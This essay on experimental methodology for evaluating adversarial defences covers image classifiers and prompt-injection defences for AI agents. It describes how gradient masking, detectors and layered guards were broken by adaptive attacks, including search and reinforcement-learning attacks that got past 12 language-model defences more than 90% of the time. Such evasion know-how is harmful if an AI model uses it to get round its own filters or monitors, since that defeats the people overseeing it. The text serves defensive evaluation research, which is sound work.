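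Research on image classifiers had learned a similar lesson some years earlier. In adversarial training, developers train a classifier on images that an attack has altered, so that it learns to label them correctly. Formally, they look for parameters θ that minimise

sum over training pairs (x, y) of the largest loss L(f(x + δ), y) over all permitted changes δ

where the loss L measures how wrong the classifier's answer is. They approximate the worst δ with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random change, repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that increases the loss, and after each step pulls the change back within the permitted limit.

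Researchers proposed many refinements of this method. One of the best known, TRADES, balances accuracy on ordinary images against robustness to altered ones. Its reported robust error (100% minus robust accuracy) was 43.4% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that plain adversarial training ended with a robust error of 51.4% but had briefly reached 43.2% partway through. After that, the classifier kept improving on its training images but got worse on new ones.

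The published TRADES result came from a model whose training was stopped early. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust error rose to 50.6%. When they stopped plain adversarial training early, using the same network and attack as the TRADES paper, its robust error was 42.3%, slightly better than the published TRADES result. The apparent advantage of TRADES therefore came largely from early stopping.

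Rice and colleagues had chosen when to stop training by looking at the test images, which a developer shouldn't do. To check whether this mattered, they set aside 1,000 training images and used those instead. On a smaller network, this gave a robust error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% with the test images.

Settings other than stopping time also differed. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) lists the settings behind 21 methods, whose training lengths ranged from 30 to 300 passes over the data. The methods also used three different values of weight decay, a penalty that keeps a model's parameters small. Raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased robust accuracy against a PGD attack from 49.45% to 56.60%. Accuracy on ordinary images rose only from 85.87% to 86.07%, so researchers would not have noticed the effect from that measure.

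Their results allow a direct comparison of the two methods at two values of weight decay. These are robust accuracies for the same type of network under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks:

| Weight decay | Plain adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 48.72% | 50.94% |
| 0.0005 | 52.19% | 53.83% |

With equal weight decay, TRADES is about two points better than plain training. If TRADES gets the higher weight decay and plain training the lower, the lead grows to five points. If the values are swapped, plain training is better by more than a point. A paper could have reported any of these results without an arithmetic error.

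Giving both methods identical settings isn't always fair, because a setting that suits one may handicap the other. Pang and colleagues found that a weight decay of 0.0005 made the model much worse with some activation functions (the formulas that shape the signal inside a network), so they used a tenth of that value. When the best setting differs between methods, researchers should give each the same amount of tuning, on data they don't use for the final test.

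### Extra data, larger networks and leaderboards

Later leaderboards make some of these confounders visible. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) fixed the size of the permitted change for each dataset and ran AutoAttack on every submitted model themselves. Each entry lists the network and shows whether it was trained on extra data, which can be a large advantage. Of the remedies that Rice and colleagues combined with early stopping, only training on additional images clearly improved the result, lowering robust error to 40.2%.

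On an early version of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, one paper held first and third place, with a robust accuracy of 66.58% using extra data and 64.64% without. The leaderboard flags the use of extra data so that readers don't credit the gap of about two points to a better training method. The two models also used networks of different sizes, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure the effect of the data. A leaderboard sorts finished models by their known differences, but an experiment would retrain them so that they differed in only one respect.

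RobustBench also has no undefended controls in its main ranking, so readers can't see how much a defence reduces ordinary accuracy. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, added controls for 186 RobustBench models. The defended CIFAR-10 models in the largest group were on average 12.0 points less accurate on unaltered images than the best undefended model, but 7.6 points less accurate than undefended models with the same or a similar network. More than a third of the apparent loss of accuracy was therefore due to the choice of network. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, matching the networks in this way reduced the gap from 17.9 to 8.5 points.

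These controls are approximate. For about half of the 186 models, Bunzel found no published accuracy for exactly the same network and used the figure for a related one. The undefended models also came from other teams with their own training settings, so the problem that Pang and colleagues described may remain.

### Removing one part at a time

Many defences have several parts, and their developers want to know which ones are worth keeping. In an ablation, researchers remove one part, repeat the test and attribute any change in the result to that part. This works well if the parts act independently, but otherwise the result depends on which other parts were present.

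Suppose the email company adds a second filter that catches exactly the same messages as the first. Removing either one leaves the success rate at 4%, so an ablation that removes one filter at a time would make both look useless, even though removing both brings the rate back to 40%.

*MutMem* (2026) tests layers of protection for the stored memory of an AI agent. With no protection, planted entries got through for 94 of 100 targets. A layer that checked signed labels removed all of them. Adding a detector changed nothing, and a further layer, designed to withhold suspicious entries, had none to withhold. *MutMem* therefore gives no estimate of that layer's effect. A developer who read the unchanged result as proof that the layer doesn't work might remove it, leaving the agent unprotected if an attacker learned to forge the labels.

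Percentages for single layers can also refer to different groups of attacks. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that its content filter reduced the success of the most sophisticated attacks by 42%, while its response check stopped about 60% of the attacks that had already passed two other layers. The two layers faced different attacks, so the higher figure doesn't show that the response check is the better defence.

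Researchers also have to decide what "removed" means. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, studied this in a gateway that they had built to screen an AI agent's requests to outside tools. Its early stages handle the clear cases and forward the uncertain ones to a classifier. In a test with 25,000 prompts, 7,453 reached the classifier. They then switched it off in three ways and counted how many of the gateway's final decisions changed:

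- If the forwarded prompts continued as though the gateway had allowed them, 674 decisions changed, even though later checks still blocked most of these prompts.
- If the prompts stayed unresolved, so that the gateway's default of blocking applied to most of them, 135 decisions changed.
- If the gateway used its own fallback, which treats a missing verdict as "malicious", 12 decisions changed.

All three are reasonable meanings of "off", but they mostly measure the rules around the classifier. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş suggest a complementary test called substitution. They kept the classifier in place but replaced its verdict on every prompt, first with "malicious" and then with "harmless". The gateway's decisions differed between the two runs on only 152 prompts, so no classifier in that position could affect more than 152 decisions.

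All 152 were attacks. The gateway's other rules blocked the harmless prompts regardless of the classifier's output, so even a perfect classifier could do no better than one that labelled every prompt malicious. The real classifier did slightly worse because it let 12 attacks through. Crediting the classifier with 674 decisions in an ablation would have encouraged the developers to improve a part that could hardly affect the outcome.

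These tests covered one unusually strict system, and its builders ran them. The builders found the same pattern in a simulated gateway made from public classifiers, but only when almost everything the early stages forwarded was an attack. They also reviewed evaluations of 19 layered defences. Sixteen measured the contribution of parts by removing or isolating them, and none used constant verdicts.

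### Testing every combination

A factorial design tests every combination of parts. The comparison of TRADES and weight decay was a small example, with two methods and two settings. Its results were close to additive, since raising weight decay helped both methods by roughly three points. When the effect of one part depends on another, statisticians speak of an interaction. For two parts A and B, it is

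interaction = (result with A and B − result with B only) − (result with A only − result with neither)

An interaction of zero means that A adds the same amount whether or not B is present.

Yingyan He (2026), in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, a master's thesis, used this design on an assistant that looks up UK building regulations before answering. An attacker had planted false documents in its collection. The defence had three layers. A source filter removed passages from documents that weren't on an approved list, a graph check compared stored facts with trusted values, and an answer check withheld any answer that it couldn't confirm from the cited sources. He asked 72 questions that the attacker had targeted, three times each, with all eight combinations:

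| Layers switched on | Attack success | Questions refused | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% |
| Source filter | 2.3% | 0% | 85.6% |
| Graph check | 16.7% | 0% | 44.9% |
| Answer check | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% |
| Source filter and graph check | 1.9% | 0.9% | 84.3% |
| Source filter and answer check | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% |
| Graph check and answer check | 4.6% | 68.5% | 6.9% |
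| All three | 0% | 79.6% | 16.7% |

The last column counts a refusal as a wrong answer. Used alone, the source filter raised the share of correct answers by 43.5 points. When the answer check was already on, the filter added only 14.8 points, so the interaction was −28.7 points. In an ablation that started from the complete defence, the filter's measured effect would have been less than 10 points.

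Interactions between defences can also make a combination work better than any of its parts. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), defences that relied on the model's own judgement each allowed at least one leak with a severity of 0.9 or more, where 1 means full disclosure. Together, they kept the worst leak to 0.10. But a separate filter on the model's output, used alone, stopped every leak in 15,000 attacks. If researchers had started from a system with that filter and counted leaks, they would have found no benefit from adding the other defences.

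Factorial designs quickly become large, because each additional part doubles the number of combinations to test. Three parts need 8 combinations, and ten need 1,024. These designs also don't make small effects easier to measure. The graph check changed the share of correct answers by less than 3 points in every combination, while the undefended system varied from 38.9% to 47.2% over its three runs, so the experiment couldn't show whether the check helped.

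### Comparing defences at equal usefulness

The attack success column in He's results makes the complete defence look perfect, although it refused almost 80% of the questions. A defence can always reduce attacks by making the system do less. If the email filter blocks 30% of all mail at random, attack success falls from 40% to 28%, although the filter can't detect attacks at all. For a filter that blocks a share b of all mail at random,

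success rate with the filter = success rate without it × (1 − b)

A random filter would have to block 90% of all mail to cut the attack success rate from 40% to 4%. Random blocking can serve as another control. The researchers can measure what share of harmless mail the real filter blocks, then calculate the success rate if a random filter blocked the same share of all mail. If the real filter blocks 1% of harmless mail, random blocking would leave a success rate of 39.6%. Almost the whole fall to 4% would then come from distinguishing attacks from ordinary messages.

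The same calculation shows that the answer check in He's experiment, used alone, was no better than random refusal at preventing attacks. It reduced attack success from 15.7% to 4.6%, apparently a 71% improvement. But it refused 72.2% of the questions, and refusing that share at random would have reduced attack success to 4.4%. The check also disproportionately refused good answers. Only 16.7% of the answers it let through were correct, compared with 42.1% with no defence. On questions that the attacker hadn't targeted, the share of correct answers fell from 89.7% to 15.4%.

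The source filter blocked nothing and did not reduce accuracy on those questions. This was an easy test, because every legitimate document was on the filter's approved list. He therefore added a genuine amendment to the regulations, left it off the list and wrote 20 questions that depended on it. The assistant answered 17 correctly with the amendment off the list and 16 with it on. The filter caused no measurable loss only because the amendment's content reached the model through the stored facts, which the filter doesn't inspect. The planted documents used the same route. A test of the email filter likewise needs harmless messages that the filter might block, such as a colleague's request to forward an invoice.

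Failing to detect a difference does not show that a defence preserves usefulness, because a small test can miss even large losses. Researchers can instead decide beforehand how large a loss they would accept, then check whether the confidence interval excludes anything worse. In one study, the limit was 5 points. The source filter passed narrowly in one configuration, where it caused no average loss and the interval extended to a loss of 4.64 points. In another configuration, the filter caused a loss of 32 points.

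Two filters are hard to compare if they have different false-positive rates, meaning they block different shares of harmless messages. Suppose filter A stops 90% of injections and blocks 5% of harmless messages, while filter B stops 80% and blocks 1%. Most filters give each message a score and block those above a threshold, so researchers can raise A's threshold until its false-positive rate is also 1%. If A then stops only 70% of injections, B is better for users who can't tolerate a false-positive rate above 1%. The ranking may be different at 5%, so researchers should choose a rate that users would accept, or report results at several rates.

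Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş set thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible with a false-positive rate of at most 5%. In one ablation, they removed a memory of known attack patterns from their gateway. It then missed 258 more attacks but wrongly blocked 206 fewer harmless prompts, and its false-positive rate fell from 4.16% to 2.51%. Counting only the missed attacks would overstate the memory's value, since a lower threshold elsewhere might have caught some of them with the same number of false alarms.

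Researchers should set the threshold on one collection of harmless messages and measure the false-positive rate on another, and both need to be large. In a test on 200 harmless messages, a filter that wrongly blocks 1% of such messages on average has about a 13% chance of blocking none. Whether a given rate is acceptable to users also depends on how rare attacks are in their mail.

Some defences have no threshold, such as a rule that the assistant must never send mail to a new address. Researchers can give the assistant ordinary tasks, such as summarising a thread and replying to it, and compare defences at settings where it completes about the same share. If no settings make the shares equal, they should report attack success and task completion together. If one defence allows 2% of attacks and 60% task completion, and another allows 5% and 90%, the better choice depends on how much harm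 an attack does and how much the user needs the work done.

The researchers can also hide an instruction in each job and count how often the assistant completes the job without following the hidden instruction. A filter that blocks the whole message gets no credit for that job if the user needed the rest of the message.

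## Whether the attack was strong enough

A control condition shows how much a defence changes the result of one attack. If that attack is weak, the comparison can be fair and still give little information about security. The experiment measures security through the attack, so researchers have to test the attack itself before they can trust a low success rate.

### What a failed attack leaves open

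Robust accuracy is an average of worst cases. Let 1[f(x′) = y] equal 1 if the classifier labels the altered input x′ correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Then

robust accuracy = average over (x, y) of the minimum of 1[f(x′) = y] over all permitted x′

A single permitted change that fools the classifier makes the minimum for that input 0. An attack A examines some of the permitted changes and returns one of them, A(x). The minimum covers A(x) along with everything the attack never tried, so

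robust accuracy ≤ average over (x, y) of 1[f(A(x)) = y]

Researchers measure a model's accuracy under the attack they used, which is only an upper bound on its true robust accuracy. Suppose a classifier labels 100 photographs correctly and an attack makes it fail on 40 of them. The measured robust accuracy is 60%, but the true figure for these photographs could be anywhere from 0% to 60%.

Running more attacks can lower the bound on robust accuracy if researchers count a photograph as safe only when every attack fails on it, as Carlini and colleagues recommend. For example, if two attacks each fool the classifier on a different half of the photographs, either one alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, but together they give 0%.

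An attack success rate is instead a lower bound. Leaving chance aside, the best attacker within the threat model could succeed against the email filter at least 4% of the time.

### One step of a gradient attack

Most strong attacks on image classifiers use the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel changes. An attacker with white-box access can calculate it. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, write the repeated step of PGD, the attack that developers use in adversarial training, for a limit on the change to each pixel, as

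x_next = Proj(x + α · sign(∇L(x, y)))

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and sign keeps only the direction of each entry, as +1, −1 or 0. The step size is α, and Proj moves any pixel that has passed the limit back to it.

Take an image with only two pixels, whose brightnesses are 0.50 and 0.40, and a classifier that calculates

score = 2 × (first pixel) − 3 × (second pixel) + 0.32

and answers "stop sign" if the score is positive. The score is 0.12, and the answer is correct. The attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.03 and uses a step size of 0.02. The loss rises as the score falls, so the attack darkens the first pixel and brightens the second. After one step the pixels are 0.48 and 0.42, and the score is 0.02. A second full step would give 0.46 and 0.44, which is outside the limit, so the projection sets them to 0.47 and 0.43. The score is now −0.03, and the classifier no longer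 answers "stop sign".

An experimenter who had stopped after one step would have counted this image as safe. In a real network the gradient also changes from point to point, so attacks usually need many more steps.

### Gradient masking

Suppose the developers now round the score to two decimal places before the classifier compares it with zero. A very small change to either pixel does not change the rounded score, so the gradient is zero and the attack never changes the pixels. The pixel values 0.47 and 0.43 still fool the classifier, even though the failed attack makes the image look safe. This is called gradient masking, in which a defence deprives the attacker of a useful gradient without removing the vulnerability.

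An attacker can bypass the rounding by changing one pixel at a time by 0.01 and measuring the change in the score. The score changes by 0.02 for the first pixel and 0.03 for the second, which is enough to recover the direction of the original gradient. Tramèr and colleagues use a similar example of very fine rounding to explain why black-box attacks sometimes succeed where white-box attacks fail.

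Gradient masking was common. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-examined nine defenses from that year's ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The defenses' developers had argued that they were robust to white-box attackers, but seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks within the original threat models broke six of those seven completely and one partly.

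They found three causes of masking and a way round each. Some defences contain a step, such as rounding, that has no useful gradient. The attacker runs these defences normally but calculates the gradient as if that step were a smooth one that does nearly the same thing. Other defences change each input at random, so the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next, and the attacker averages the gradient over many runs. Defences that feed an input through a long chain of calculations can make the gradient shrink towards zero or grow enormously. The attacker then searches over a different set of variables, chosen to avoid the long chain.

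One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. The developers combined this with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues reproduced that figure with the developers' own attack, then lowered it to 30% by replacing the jump from zero to one with a gradual slope when calculating the gradient. Adversarial training without the encoding gave 47% robust accuracy under their attacks, so adding the encoding had made the classifier less robust. They explain that the developers had trained the model against their own weak attack, which did little to make it robust to stronger ones.

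Another defence randomly resized and padded each image. Its developers measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack, which covered a small fixed set of resizing and padding patterns. They dismissed an attack over many more patterns as "computationally impossible". An attack that averaged the gradient over random draws of the resizing and padding reduced the accuracy to 0%.

The two methods that didn't mask gradients were both forms of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues couldn't reduce the robust accuracy of either below what its developers had claimed, although one of those claims was only about 16%.

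### Adaptive attacks that were still too weak

Researchers responded by testing against adaptive attacks. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences tested in this way rose from almost none in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose 13 recent defences from leading conferences and reduced the accuracy of every one below the published figure, although nearly all the defences' developers had tried adaptive attacks. They chose the 13 to illustrate different ideas, not at random, so the result doesn't estimate how many defences fail in general. But they selected them before they knew the results, and they report every defence they initially selected.

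One of the defences, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which signals survive, so the loss jumps and the gradient is valid only in a very small region. The developers intended this to stop gradient attacks. They tested an adversarially trained version with attacks of 20 to 40 steps and attacks carried over from other models, and reported 50.0% robust accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 slightly perturbed copies of the image at each step, and after 100 steps robust accuracy was 0.16%.

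In another case, unrelated to masking, a detector added random noise to each image and rejected the image if the classifier's scores shifted too much, on the theory that altered images are less stable than genuine ones. It reportedly detected 71.4% of altered images. Standard attacks produce images that are unusually unstable or on which the classifier is unusually confident, and the detector caught both kinds. Tramèr and colleagues instead looked for altered images whose scores matched those of a genuine image from another category. The detector caught 17% of these, and a more elaborate version caught 10%. When the attackers also averaged over the noise, it caught none, and every image still fooled the classifier.

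The detector's developers had averaged over the noise too, but their attack still had the wrong objective. It maximised the classifier's error, which made the images conspicuous. Tramèr and colleagues call such an objective inconsistent, because even an input that maximises it could fail as an attack. Someone attacking the email filter could make the same mistake by searching for the message with the lowest suspicion score. That message might be harmless, passing the filter but giving the assistant no instruction.

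Much of this depends on the attacker's judgement, and some researchers have tried to reduce that dependence by standardising the attack. AutoAttack, the set of four attacks behind the RobustBench leaderboard, runs without manual tuning and gives different defences the same test. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) say that such combinations seem more reliable than single attacks but can also fail unnoticed. They re-examined six models from a widely used robustness benchmark and concluded that the published figures might be unreliable. Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all 13 defences they studied.

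### Signs that an attack is failing

Carlini and colleagues collected checks that any working attack must pass. For example, raising the limit on how much an attack may change an input still allows every smaller change, so if the attack then succeeds less often, its search is at fault.

| Check | Result if the attack works | What another result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Double the number of steps | The success rate stays the same | The search stopped too early |
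| Compare many steps with one | Many steps succeed more often | The search gets stuck or its steps are too large |
| Raise the limit on changes | The success rate rises | The attack wastes the extra freedom |
| Remove the limit | The attack succeeds on every image | The search misses failures that certainly exist |
| Run a black-box attack | It succeeds less often than the white-box attack | The defence masks its gradient |
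| Try at least 10,000 random changes per image | They find nothing that the attack missed | The attack overlooks easy failures |
| Fix the random numbers in a randomised defence | The attack succeeds | Something other than the randomness is stopping it |
| Attack the model without its protective parts | The attack succeeds | A part not meant as protection is stopping the attack |

Testing an attack with no limit on how much it can change the image is a useful check because the attack should always succeed. An attacker who can change anything can replace a photograph of a stop sign with one of a speed-limit sign. Even changing each pixel by at most half the brightness range can turn any image uniform grey, and the classifier can then only guess. If an attack can't fool the classifier under those conditions, its failure under a strict limit is not evidence that the classifier is robust.

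The number of steps matters because a real attacker is unlikely to stop at the number an experimenter chose. Carlini and colleagues see few realistic threat models in which an attacker can run 100 steps but not 1,000. White-box attacks on CIFAR-10 usually converge within that range, though they cite one case that needed a million steps. Black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries.

Some developers had published signs that their own attacks were too weak. For thermometer encoding, images altered to fool a different model reduced accuracy to 67%, while the supposedly stronger white-box attack left it at 80%. For another of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke, the original attacks did not reduce accuracy to zero even with unreasonably large changes to the inputs. The published results for the noise-based detector contained no clear warning sign, partly because its developers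 had reported little beyond the detection rates.

Passing the checks proves little. Carlini and colleagues warn against following their list mechanically, and say that some useless defences would pass while some of the best ones don't meet every item. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object to a trend of treating five signs listed by Athalye and colleagues as a conclusive test for masking. They are especially concerned with defences that add random noise inside the network, where the signs don't cover every case.

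Pintor and colleagues automated part of the diagnosis with software that monitors the attack as it runs. It begins with a small sample of images and checks whether the gradient is missing or zero. It also shifts each image very slightly in 100 random ways and raises an alarm if the loss changes by 10% or more on average. After the attack, it looks for three further faults:

- The attack found an image that fooled the classifier but returned a different one.
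- The loss was still falling noticeably in the last ten steps.
- The altered image fools the simplified copy of the model on which the attack ran, but not the defended model itself.

If the attack fails without setting off any of these alarms, the software runs it again with no limit on the changes. Most of the alarms point to a specific repair, such as averaging the gradient or taking more steps, but a person still has to adapt the attack to the defence.

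The first fault on the list had gone unnoticed in the four most popular Python libraries for such attacks. Their implementations of PGD returned the last image they reached, even if an earlier one had fooled the classifier, so a successful attack could be recorded as a failure. Pintor and colleagues used their method to correct the evaluations of seven defences. They compare the method to software testing, which can find known kinds of bug but can't establish that none remain.

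### Planting a weakness for the attack to find

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, describe a positive control for attacks on image classifiers. They modify the defended model so that a successful attack must exist, then run the original attack against it. If the attack fails on the modified model too, it is too weak to test the defense.

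For each test image, the procedure is:

1. Generate many slightly altered copies of the image. Some lie well inside the permitted limit and others exactly on it.
2. Pass all the copies through the defended network, except for its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer to give one answer for the original and the inner copies and another for the copies on the limit.
4. If the new layer separates the two groups perfectly, run the original attack on the modified model. Otherwise, skip the image.

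Every copy on the limit is now a permitted change that alters the model's answer. An attack that finds no such change has missed one that the experimenters know exists. Most of the defended network stays the same, so whatever hampered the attack in the original experiment should hamper it here too.

Zimmermann and colleagues also check whether the planted weakness is too easy to find. They try about as many random changes as the attack makes queries to the model, and report how often these changes succeed. If random changes nearly always work, a good score for the real attack on this control means little.

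Detectors need a second control. The planted examples must get past the detector as well as change the classifier's answer, but if the detector rarely flags anything in the modified task, an attack that ignores it would still pass. In the inverted test, the attack must instead find a change that the detector flags. An attack that passes only one of the two tests probably doesn't take the detector into account.

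Zimmermann and colleagues applied the control to 13 published defences, and the original attacks failed it on 11. Later work had already broken nine of those 11. They inspected the other two, found serious problems in the evaluations and broke both defences with stronger attacks. They regard all 13 original evaluations as weak, so the control missed two. They knew about most of the breaks in advance and adapted the control to each defence, so this was an easier trial than predicting which new defences would fail. If an attack fails the control, the evaluation is no longer evidence that the defence is good, but that doesn't prove the defence is bad.

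The same idea would work for the email filter. The researchers could make a copy that ignores, for example, any message laid out as meeting minutes, and give it to the people or program attacking the real filter without mentioning the gap. If the attackers never find the gap, their failures against the real filter are weak evidence that it is secure. A simpler control is to have the user ask the assistant directly to forward the invoice. If the assistant can't do that, perhaps because its sending tool is broken, no injection could have succeeded.

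### Twelve defences for language models

Research on language models repeated much of this history. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) observe that developers usually tested defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection on fixed sets of old attacks, or with general-purpose attack programs given little computing power. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 such defences with attacks adapted to each one. Developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

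The attacks followed a loop in which an attacker proposes a text, sees how the defended system responds, and revises the most promising attempts. The team ran this loop in four ways. The first used gradients. The second trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for attempts that come closer to success. In the third, the search attack, a language model rewrote earlier attempts and a second model scored them. The fourth relied on people, in an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The team chose the methods to suit each defence and checked the successful attacks by hand.

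The defences worked in different ways:

- **Instructions to the model.** Spotlighting marks which text is trusted, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. RPO, which adds an optimised instruction against jailbreaks, fell to reinforcement learning in 98% of cases.
- **Further training.** The developers of MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, reported a success rate of 2%. The search attack reached 96%. Reinforcement learning succeeded in every case against two similar defences, Circuit Breakers and StruQ.
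- **Separate detectors.** The search attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against three detectors and 71% against a fourth, PIGuard.
- **Hidden checks.** MELON runs the assistant a second time with a different, harmless request, and raises an alarm if the assistant tries to take the same actions. On one model, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without information about MELON and 95% with it.

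The last pair of figures illustrates Kerckhoffs' principle. Keeping the design secret reduced the success rate by 19 percentage points, but the attacker still succeeded three times out of four.

Nasr and colleagues relate the failures of further training to experience with images, where training on a fixed collection of attacks did little. In their view, only adversarial training that keeps searching for new attacks gives meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack it searches for.

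The jump from 2% to 96% overstates what clever wording contributes. The lower figure comes from a fixed attack, while the search could query the system up to 800 times in each scenario, so the two rates estimate different things. A fairer comparison holds the attack constant and varies the defence. Nasr and colleagues provide the data for it, using 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a test environment in which an assistant uses tools to handle office and travel tasks. These are the results with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model:

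| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of fixed attack | Success of search attack | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| Protect AI detector | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
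| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |

PIGuard and MELON performed perfectly against the fixed attack. Against the search attack, PIGuard reduced the attack success rate by 29 points and MELON by 11. PIGuard also nearly halved the share of ordinary tasks that the assistant completed, so some of its advantage may come from making the assistant do less.

The fixed attack also made MetaSecAlign look more effective than it was. It succeeded 35% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B, the model MetaSecAlign was made from, and 5% of the time on MetaSecAlign, an apparent reduction of 86%. The search attack succeeded 100% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B and 96% of the time on MetaSecAlign.

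The fixed attack never succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, with or without any of the seven added defences, so its results couldn't be used to compare them. A developer who tested a useless filter on this model with this attack would have measured a success rate of 0% and might have credited the filter. The search attack succeeded 75% of the time with no defence and between 47% and 81% of the time with one. Nasr and colleagues think a larger budget would have raised these rates.

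### Human attackers and varying skill

Nasr and colleagues had results from both the search attack and the contest for 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while in each of the 29 at least one human participant succeeded.

This comparison favours the humans because it sets one run of the search against many people working independently. Results varied considerably between runs, so several runs would probably have found more. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, and the other two did worse than the search. The contest is better evidence that the search missed real weaknesses than that a typical person attacks better than a program. An experimenter relying on the search alone would have called nine of the 29 scenarios safe.

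The contest also shows how much results can depend on who is attacking. In one scenario, the organisers offered the same task with and without the detector PromptGuard. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without the detector and 23.8% with it. The success rate was higher with the detector for five of the six model settings they tested. A detector that blocks suspicious text should not make an assistant easier to hijack. Participants could choose their challenges, so a more likely explanation is that the two versions drew different people or different amounts of effort. Because skill and effort were confounders, the percentages can't measure the detector's effect, but the successes still prove that people could get past it.

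### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed attack set takes few resources to run, another laboratory can repeat it exactly, and the attacker's skill can't vary between defences. However, developers may tune a defence, deliberately or not, to those particular attacks. An adaptive attack tests the claim developers usually want to make, but when it fails, readers can't tell whether the defence was strong or the attacker lacked skill, time or motivation. Motivation is a particular problem when the same people build and attack the defence. Carlini and colleagues advise them to change their frame of mind completely once the defence is finished and try as hard as possible to show that it doesn't work.

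Researchers can make defences somewhat easier to compare by fixing the search procedure and its budget instead of the attack texts. In the Gemini results, every defence faced the same search with the same limit of 800 queries, but the attack wording could adapt to each one. The comparison is still imperfect because a given search may be better suited to attacking some defences than others. Nasr and colleagues warn developers against optimising their defences to withstand these particular searches, which would turn the searches into another fixed test.

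Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is fully specified. If developers change the defence to stop that attack, they need to test the new version with a new attack. Athalye and colleagues compare this final attack to test data, which lose their value once developers have used them to make improvements.

Independent attackers can bring both skill and motivation, but they need access to a defence's code and trained models. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defences as attacking them, which is one reason Carlini and colleagues urge developers to publish both. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues estimated that only one paper re-evaluated earlier defences for every ten that proposed new ones.

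Some defenders would reply that few real attackers resemble a research team with unlimited computing time. A filter that stops crude attacks may be worth having even if an expert can defeat it, and Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors are useful for this purpose. But their figures suggest that the benefit varies widely. With Gemini, PIGuard reduced the fixed attack's success rate from 30% to 0%, while Model Armor reduced it only to 28%. A developer who wants to claim protection against unsophisticated attackers should state that threat model and measure the protection under it. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) takes a related approach, testing nine image defences against adaptive black-box attackers of varying strength.

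A similar disagreement concerns whether a defence is more robust if it only makes attacks slower or more expensive. Athalye and colleagues hold that a defence is no more robust if an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. Nasr and colleagues likewise distinguish between encryption, which present technology can't break, and a defence that an attacker can break in a day on rented computers. But a large enough increase in cost could make an attack unprofitable for a criminal who expects to earn little from each victim. The defences in the table raised the median number of queries from 13 to between 14 and 46, excluding scenarios in which the search never succeeded. An attacker targeting the email filter might need to make those extra queries only once, on a practice copy of the assistant, and could then send the successful message to thousands of users.

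Combining weak defences does not reliably produce a strong one. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested combinations of image defences against attacks designed for those combinations and found that they gave little more protection than their components did alone. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks also got past several language-model detectors used together.

Other defenders offer a proof instead of relying on failed attacks. For some image classifiers, researchers can prove that no change below a certain size alters the answer on a given image. Such proofs give a lower bound on robust accuracy, which no attack can provide. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs where they are available, but note that the proofs cover only the images examined and guarantee robustness only to small changes. In 2022, Zimmermann and colleagues still judged provable methods to be less robust than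 adversarial training.

For assistants that use tools, the argument can come from the system's design. In systems such as CaMeL, the assistant decides which actions to take before it reads any untrusted text, so an instruction hidden in that text can't add a new action. Nasr and colleagues left these systems out of their tests because the attack would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They add that such designs suit a limited range of tasks and make the assistant noticeably less useful. They suggest testing these designs on tasks where the right action depends partly on the untrusted text. For example, an email assistant that fixes its list of recipients before opening a message can't be tricked into writing to a stranger, but it also can't send an invoice to a new address when a customer genuinely asks for that by email.

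## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

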